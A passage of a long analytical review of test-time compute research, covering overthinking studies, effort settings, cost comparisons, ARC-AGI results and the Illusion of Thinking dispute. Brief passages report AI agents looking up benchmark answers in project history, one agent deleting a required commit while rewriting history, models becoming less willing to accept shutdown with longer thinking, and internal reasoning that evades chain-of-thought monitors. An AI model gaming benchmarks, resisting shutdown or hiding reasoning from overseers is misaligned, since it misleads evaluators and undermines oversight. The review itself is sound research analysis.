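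On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. That is a net loss of five questions out of 198, which could be chance. The study is reasonable evidence that gains shrink as thinking gets longer, but it doesn't establish that accuracy then declines.

### Hard questions draw long answers

Zhou and colleagues also looked at 560 runs that R1-32B ended by itself. The model was right in 71.9% of runs under 4,000 tokens and in 44.7% of those over 12,000. They take the lower accuracy of the long runs as confirmation that overthinking isn't a side effect of budget forcing. But models think longer on harder questions, so long runs can be wrong more often even if thinking longer helps on every question.

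Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and thinks briefly on most of the easy ones and at length on most of the hard ones:

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

Long thinking scores higher on both kinds of question but 19 points lower overall. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model should think less. If the rates for each kind of question held, the model would score 60% by thinking briefly on every question and 72.5% by thinking at length on every question.

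Testers can avoid this error by choosing several budgets and running every question at each one. Ghosal and colleagues did this, as did Zhou and colleagues in their budget-forcing runs.

Comparing short and long answers to the same question removes only part of the problem, because an answer may be long because it went wrong early. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled s1-32B's answers until each was shorter than a set length, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. On one question they inspected, the answer under 4,000 tokens took the right approach from the start, while the one under 8,000 backtracked a lot, and stopping it sooner would not have corrected its approach.

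*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares short and long answers from eight open models on AIME and GPQA, using only questions that had both. On the easier half of the questions, short answers were more accurate for every model. On the harder half, R1 was right in 61% of its short answers and 48% of its long ones, whereas the figures for Qwen3-32B were 22% and 45%. Wrong turns make answers longer, which biases the comparison against long answers, so Qwen3-32B's result on the harder questions is good evidence that it needed the extra length. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the models differ because they were trained with different reinforcement-learning methods.

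### Tasks designed to make thinking backfire

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked Claude and the open models for a specified number of thinking tokens, with keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and used the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models. In the natural set-up, they didn't mention length, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. The controlled results are better evidence that thinking longer lowers accuracy, since in the natural set-up a model may have thought longer because it was already going wrong.

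In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits it has, such as an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant probability statements or Python code. The answer is always 2. In the controlled set-up, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements, and to about 80% with the code. Its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant material. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with the probability statements and improved with the code. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural set-up.

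o3 had more trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often started on the birthday paradox. In the controlled set-up, o3 did better when more distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task is to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely fixed this. The other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved with more thinking.

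On logic-grid puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for models from all the developers in the natural set-up. But in the controlled set-up, the paper's summary table lists Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini as improving with larger budgets, and most of the others as too noisy to show a clear trend. The paper's conclusion that all models lose focus in long deductions therefore relies mainly on the natural set-up, which is the weaker design.

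Gema and colleagues found that longer thinking did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or other standard arithmetic tests. Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy on GSM8K fall by 17 points when they inserted "Wait" to force continued thinking. The two studies used different models, but forcing a model to continue seems to lower accuracy in a way that asking it to think longer does not.

Other questions tested attitudes relevant to safety and had no right answer. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% with little thinking to 47% with the most, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

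### Effort settings on newer models

Developers train models to think for different lengths of time at different effort settings, whereas budget forcing makes a model continue when it would otherwise stop. Higher effort improved gpt-oss-20b's results on competition problems, and it improved Claude Opus 4.8's results on code even in Jain's sealed harness.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2026 on the same tasks at each of their effort levels. Total scores often rose with effort, but the models also failed some tasks that they had solved at a lower level. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had failed at low effort, and failed five that it had solved, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 15²/26, or 8.7, so the gain is significant. On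 Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. The statistic for this change is 2²/13, or 0.3, which is far from significant.

A model that solves a task at one effort level may fail it at a higher level by chance rather than from overthinking, because it can also fail when rerun at the same level. Sun and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per level. When they analysed four runs per task on another benchmark, such failures occurred at rates comparable to chance.

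In some runs, though, the extra work broke something. One task required removing sensitive data from a code repository. GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the tests required.

Higher effort can also raise a score by making an agent more likely to look up the answer. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the original fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. This supports Jain's finding that looking up answers accounts for part of the apparent gain from effort on that benchmark.

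The effect of longer thinking on visual tasks varies between models. *CaveBench* (2026) asked two models the same 200 six-step questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. From low to high effort, an OpenAI Sol model's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while a Gemini model's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's fall is a little over twice its standard error if the questions are independent, but they come in groups of ten about the same scene, so the evidence is weaker. The paper also highlights a fall by Sol from 70% to 50% on one scene, a difference of only two questions.

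In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's score on 85 visual questions rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at extra-high effort, still far below the human score. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve with more effort. According to the paper, more reasoning can't make up for the models' failure to extract the right evidence from the image.

Two other studies bear on whether long thinking does harm. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Higher effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and the paper attributes the harm from long thinking to highly complex questions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is closer to Gema and colleagues' distractor tasks. As irrelevant text became more similar to the question, models thought longer and got more answers wrong. The confusing text could have caused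 both, so this result doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors.

### Reasoning that uses no thinking tokens

All these studies measure thinking by the number of tokens a model writes, but models also compute internally as they produce each token. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) addresses this internal computation because overseers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is planning. In one of the institute's tests, models solved mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes.

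Those solutions would appear at zero thinking tokens on a chart of accuracy against thinking tokens. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written working when their base model predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. A newer model may therefore write less on a given problem because it does more of the reasoning internally, so giving two generations of models the same number of thinking tokens doesn't give them the same amount of reasoning.

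Token counts can also overstate how much a model reasons, as when budget forcing sends it into a loop. Limiting the number of reasoning steps doesn't reliably control how long a model thinks. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1-32B different step limits, it wrote a similar number of tokens under each, because it wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer.

An agent can make more model calls with reasoning switched off than with it on. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every effort level.

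## Scores set against cost

Token counts don't fully measure how much a model reasons, so testers can instead compare models given the same amount of money, computation or time. Each choice favours different models.

### What to hold equal

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, since providers bill for them, but models divide text into tokens differently. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) lists open models with vocabularies from about 100,000 to 262,000 distinct tokens, and a model with a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. Larger models also use more computation to produce each token, so comparing models at equal token budgets favours the larger ones by ignoring that difference.

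Dollars are what most customers care about. The cost of a question is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

and providers bill thinking tokens as output. The drawback is that a price includes the provider's margin. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and cut the charge for cached input, text that the model has already processed, by 60%. Price cuts like these make a model look more efficient even if it does exactly as much computation as before. A comparison in dollars favours companies that accept thin margins.

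Counting arithmetic operations excludes the provider's profit margin, but it favours models that use only a small part of their network for each token. It also requires design details that developers of closed models don't publish.

Elapsed time matters to a person waiting for an answer. Comparing systems by elapsed time favours those that make many attempts in parallel, because 80 simultaneous attempts take only as long as the slowest one. Elapsed time also depends on how fast the provider's chips are and how busy its servers are.

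### When the cheaper model costs more

A model with a lower listed price per token can cost more to run, which matters because many customers choose a model by that price. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks, including AIME, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench. They defined a model's listed price as the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens, and compared all 28 pairs of models on each benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run.

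A model with a lower token price can cost more to run, mainly because it thinks for longer. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749, though both used a similar method and reached the correct answer. Flash's answer cost about 2.5 times as much, even though its output tokens cost $3 per million and GPT-5.2's cost $14. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs as if thinking tokens were free, the average number of these price reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

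The 21.8% figure overstates how often a buyer would be surprised. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking off, so models with lower listed prices often cost more than Haiku simply because they ran with thinking on. In the paper's cost table, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Haiku, including the most extreme one, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Without Haiku, 30 of 189 comparisons (16%) are reversed.

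More than half of those 30 reversals are between models with similar listed prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed at $14.00, cost more than GPT-5.2, listed at $15.75, on all nine benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash, listed at $3.50, cost more than Kimi K2.5, listed at $3.60, on seven. The other 14 reversals are between models whose listed prices clearly differ, and Gemini 3 Flash has the lower listed price in eight of them.

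Flash has a listed price 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run across all nine benchmarks, $643 against $527. That total depends heavily on the mix of questions. Flash was cheaper on five of the benchmarks, and nearly all of its extra cost came from MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. It averaged about 24,000 thinking tokens on an MMLU-Pro question and 17,000 on an AIME problem, even though AIME problems usually take much more working. One possible cause is repetitive loops, which a low temperature can make more likely, and the paper lists a temperature of 0.2 for Flash.

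The cost of one question also varies between runs of the same model. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. This variation matters when budgeting for a single answer, but much less when budgeting for a whole benchmark. The standard deviation between runs was about 29% of the mean for a single problem. For a total over 60 problems of similar cost, it would be 29% / √60, or about 4%.

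The study doesn't analyse accuracy, so it can't show which model is better value. One way to combine cost and accuracy is to divide the average cost of an attempt by the chance that it is correct. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 20% of the time costs 10 cents per correct answer, the same as one that costs 9 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time. But the first model is only as good value if the user can recognise a correct answer, a condition that also limits the use of pass@k.

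### Building a Pareto frontier

Another way to compare models is to plot score against cost and find the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model scores higher at the same or lower cost, or matches its score at a lower cost.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, publishes the cost per task alongside each score. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This table combines results that ARC Prize gave at the end of 2025 with later ones from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*:

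| System | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2025 contest | $0.20 | 24% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | $1.68 | 62.2% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 64,000 thinking tokens | $2.20 | 37.6% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | $2.39 | 71.7% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | $2.74 | 72.1% | Yes |

The frontier consists of the systems that score higher than every cheaper system in the table. Opus 4.5 is not on it because Opus 4.8 at low effort scores higher and costs less. The contest winner has the lowest score but is on the frontier because it is the cheapest system. Its position is approximate because the contest used a different private set of puzzles.

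A very small difference in score can put a setting on the frontier. High effort beats medium by 0.4 points, which is half a puzzle on a test of 120. A place on the frontier also doesn't show that a setting is good value for money. Moving from low to medium effort costs about $7.50 for each additional puzzle solved, while moving from medium to high costs about $85.

The frontier also depends on whether models are compared by dollars or by output tokens. Artificial Analysis draws a frontier of each kind, per task, for its Intelligence Index, a combined score over several benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's models occupied most of both frontiers. Anthropic and Meta also had models on the dollar frontier, but Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model from another company on the token frontier. Meta's place on the dollar frontier therefore seems to come from low prices rather than short answers.

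### Counting operations in open models

Prucs and colleagues built the frontier of scores against compute, which they measured in arithmetic operations. They tested 19 open models on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each model answered each question once, with the largest token limit it could handle.

Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the model uses, so

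operations ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens

This leaves out much of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Prucs and colleagues estimate that attention makes up about 12% of a typical model's operations at 4,000 tokens and over half at 32,000, so they add it to the formula. Doubling the length of a long run more than doubles its computation, which a token count doesn't show.

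The distinction between total parameters and parameters in use matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of their network into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, because it uses only 8 of its 128 experts. Not counting attention, it needs about 6 × 10¹³ operations to generate 10,000 tokens. A dense model with 30 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, could generate only 1,000 tokens with the same number of operations.

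Mixture-of-experts models lead the frontier in the study, particularly on the harder tests. Prucs and colleagues credit the architecture, but the mixture-of-experts models they list are all versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B or gpt-oss-20b. Both were recent, while several dense models were older or not trained to reason at length.

A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a dense model from the same family that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 83.3% to its 76.7% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems, and 71.7% to its 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of 17 questions. The architecture therefore probably helps. However, holding 30 billion parameters takes far more memory than holding 4 billion, and a count of operations doesn't include memory.

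### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, an average gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. The figure is an estimate because OpenAI never sold that version of o3. The 87.5% score is good evidence that the system could solve most of the puzzles at some price, but it doesn't show how well the system would perform at the prices customers ordinarily pay.

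ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different reasoning levels. Each line shows how a model's score changes with its budget, measured in dollars. ARC Prize notes that the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

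| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Only the adapter runs at maximum and high effort are on the frontier for the whole table. In the standard harness, the maximum-effort run scored highest and cost the least. More thinking per move probably meant fewer wasted moves, much as GPT-5.6 Luna made fewer model calls once reasoning was on. An agent's run can therefore cost more because of wasted moves rather than more thinking.

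The adapter mattered more than the effort setting. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing the conversation greatly raised its score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is a very large gain. After Astra's release, people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores came from different harnesses.

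GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives its two scores along with those of its rivals. The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness but matches the adapter scores of the other two models:

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
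| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Astra's score of 100% is evidence of what a customer can get from it with OpenAI's features switched on. It doesn't show that Astra is the best of the three at these games without those features, because the harnesses differ and all three scores are close to the ceiling. The standard scores compare the models under the same conditions, and Fable 5.2 leads on those by 11 points.

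Larger budgets don't explain the progress on this test. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in a run that cost about $10,000. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run scored about 63% and cost about $26,000. Its low-effort run cost even more but scored only 17.5%.

### How much of the progress was longer thinking?

The first reasoning models combined reasoning training with much longer answers. In 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure the combined gain by estimating how much more training compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It plotted the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the training compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute.

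By one estimate, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for several pairs of models on three benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

To split the gain, Epoch used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. It treated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of reasoning training, and the further gain from turning thinking on as the effect of test-time compute. The two effects were roughly equal. Since they multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about a threefold gain from each.

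Epoch calls these estimates highly uncertain. There are few models to fit a curve to, some scores may reflect contamination, and Claude 3.7 may not simply be Claude 3.5 with reasoning training. The fit also leaves out other improvements in training methods, which could make the estimate too low. The total also depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, because larger thinking budgets gave larger gains.

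The even split probably overstates the effect of training. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off, so part of the half attributed to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking then multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that longer thinking accounts for most of the improvement. He also compared Claude models before reasoning training, after it, and with extended thinking on, and found that most of the rise in benchmark scores came with the extra thinking. Ord and Epoch differ partly because Ord measures improvement in benchmark points and Epoch measures it in multiples of training compute. When scores follow an S-shaped curve, the same multiple of compute can add very different numbers of points, depending on where a model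 starts on the curve.

In another 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used the charts OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If the trend held, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking would take a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. The difference matters because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but someone pays for thinking each time the model is used.

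One objection is that the effects of training and longer thinking can't be separated cleanly, because reasoning training is what makes long thinking useful. Suppose an ordinary model scores 40% with short answers and 45% with long ones, and a trained version scores 50% and 80%. Starting from the ordinary model with short answers, training adds 10 points and longer thinking then adds 30. In the other order, longer thinking adds 5 points and training then adds 35. The order therefore determines whether most of the 40-point gain is attributed to thinking or to training. Epoch and Ord both add training first, which attributes more of the gain to thinking. Ord's point about cost still holds, because the trained model scores only 50% unless someone pays for the long answers.

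Another objection is that the price of any given score falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, after using open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and adjusting for cheaper hardware. An answer that needs expensive thinking this year may therefore soon be affordable, even if the newest capabilities stay expensive.

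Results from 2026 fit this pattern. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Its listed prices are a fifth of the older model's, so most of the saving comes from lower prices. The rest is consistent with OpenAI's claim in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models use fewer output tokens. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the lower price reflects less computation and how much reflects a smaller margin.

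Prucs and colleagues report a trend that doesn't depend on prices, but their measure is weak. They divide a model's average accuracy by the logarithm of its operations per question and find that the result rose from 2023 to 2025. A model with 60% accuracy and 10¹⁵ operations gets the same value as one with 64% and 10¹⁶, so only 4 more points of accuracy offset ten times the computation. The rise could come almost entirely from higher accuracy, with no fall in computation.

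Cost has fallen most on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 88.0% for $0.67 per puzzle, while the o3 preview got about the same score at nearly 7,000 times the cost. Part of the difference is that the o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which was wasteful. Another part may be that developers have had years to train on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, which date from 2019, and on others like them. That is less of a concern on the newer ARC-AGI-2, where the fall in cost from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 25 points higher for about three quarters of the price.

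## Puzzles of rising difficulty (the Illusion of Thinking dispute)

Researchers can't double the length of an AIME problem without changing other things about it, so ordinary benchmarks show only roughly how accuracy depends on difficulty. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles whose size the team could set. They also wanted to avoid contamination, which they suspected because models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 while people did better. They reported that accuracy collapses to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. Others replied that the experiments had measured the effects of token limits and unsolvable puzzles.

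### The four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Size N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a row with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Pairs | 11 for three pairs |
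| Blocks World | Rebuild stacks of blocks in a new order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The model reads the rules and must return the complete list of moves without using tools. A simulator then plays the list. One illegal move fails the whole answer, but extra legal moves don't. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per run. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

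Twenty-five runs at each puzzle size are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but too few to measure the low success rate that may remain. A model that solves 11% of the puzzles at a given size would still fail all 25 runs about one time in twenty.

### Three ranges and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage. Beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds of model scored zero or close to it.

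The reasoning models collapsed at between seven and nine disks on Hanoi, and most collapsed at three pairs on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move crossing with three pairs, typically around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If they are right, the puzzles had not removed the effect of exposure. Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model can know the method without having seen the answer for eight disks.

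Two other results seemed harder to explain. As puzzles grew, the models at first spent more thinking tokens, but near the point of collapse they began to spend fewer, usually while still far below the 64,000-token limit. This drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, expecting an improvement because following a method should take much less work than finding one, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

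That is a fair test for Hanoi, where the supplied algorithm determines every move, but a poor one for Checker Jumping. The algorithm supplied there tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

### How much the token limit explains

Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, most of it written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks then need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so no model could have listed the thirteen-disk solution within the token limit. Even twelve disks don't fit if the model writes the list in both its thinking and its answer. Failures at those sizes don't measure reasoning, and the revised Apple paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks.

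But the collapse starts much earlier, when the list takes only 1,300 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen assumed in the first version that a model must write out the whole list so far at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

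Shojaee and colleagues respond that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that stopped to save space would leave an unfinished list, not make a wrong move early on. Stopping by choice explains the drop in thinking tokens better than it explains these errors. Training that penalizes length, as some developers' training does, could also explain the drop, because a short failed attempt at a puzzle too hard to solve is penalized less than a long one. Nobody has shown that this happened in o3-mini, but the drop need not reflect a basic limit on how much these models can think.

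In the replication *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (July 2025) kept the required answers short. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks, asked for only the next few moves, and then repeated the request from the new position, with ten trials per setting. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the main cause of the failures. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble even with four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

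### River Crossing cases with no solution

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing is correct. A two-person boat can get up to three pairs across safely, a three-person boat up to five, and a four-person boat any number. Apple's puzzles used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Every case with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the models got zero for not solving it.

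The revised Apple paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. Its reply to critics describes the larger cases as "less suitable" because they need a bigger boat, but does not state outright that they had no solution. The collapse remains without them, since most of the models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

That failure didn't extend to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it only on solvable cases, and it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. It struggled most with a three-person boat and four or, especially, five pairs. It also reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

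The 100-pair result is weak evidence of planning, because an actor who always travels with their own agent is always safe. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. But the result does show that a model can write a long, repetitive solution without an error. The same model failed at Hanoi with eight disks, which takes only 58 more moves.

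Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty at five pairs by saying that fewer pairs are easy and that more pairs leave more room for solutions. With a boat that holds three, the second claim contradicts their own rule that more than five pairs have no solution. The larger cases that Gemini solved were easy because they used a bigger boat.

Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than a valid one, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. The prompt printed in the revised paper does not include the word "minimum".

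### Small errors over many moves

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing m moves without an error is

P(all correct) = p^m

Each extra disk in Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
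| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | below 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its success rate falls from 28% with seven disks to under 1% with nine. The model is equally reliable on each move at both sizes, but on a chart of accuracy against disks the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability. R1's results fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of its runs with eight disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve 3% with nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report its collapse.

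Independent errors don't explain everything. If they did, the first error would come at about the same point in every long solution, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. River Crossing doesn't fit either. A model that completes 11 crossings only 4% of the time gets each one right about 75% of the time, so the puzzle's difficulty lies in the individual moves rather than their number.

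Some critics blamed random sampling for the collapse, because a model that occasionally picks an unlikely token will eventually pick a wrong one in a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running R1 at temperature zero, so that it always took its most likely token. On Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. On Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, a size it had solved 44.1% of the time with sampling. Random sampling therefore doesn't seem to cause the collapse.

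This test is weaker than it looks. The prompt for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is always the same, so repeated runs without sampling give nearly the same answer, and each puzzle size amounts to little more than one trial. Temperature zero can also make R1 get stuck repeating itself. The test doesn't rule out compounding errors either, because a model's most likely token can still be wrong.

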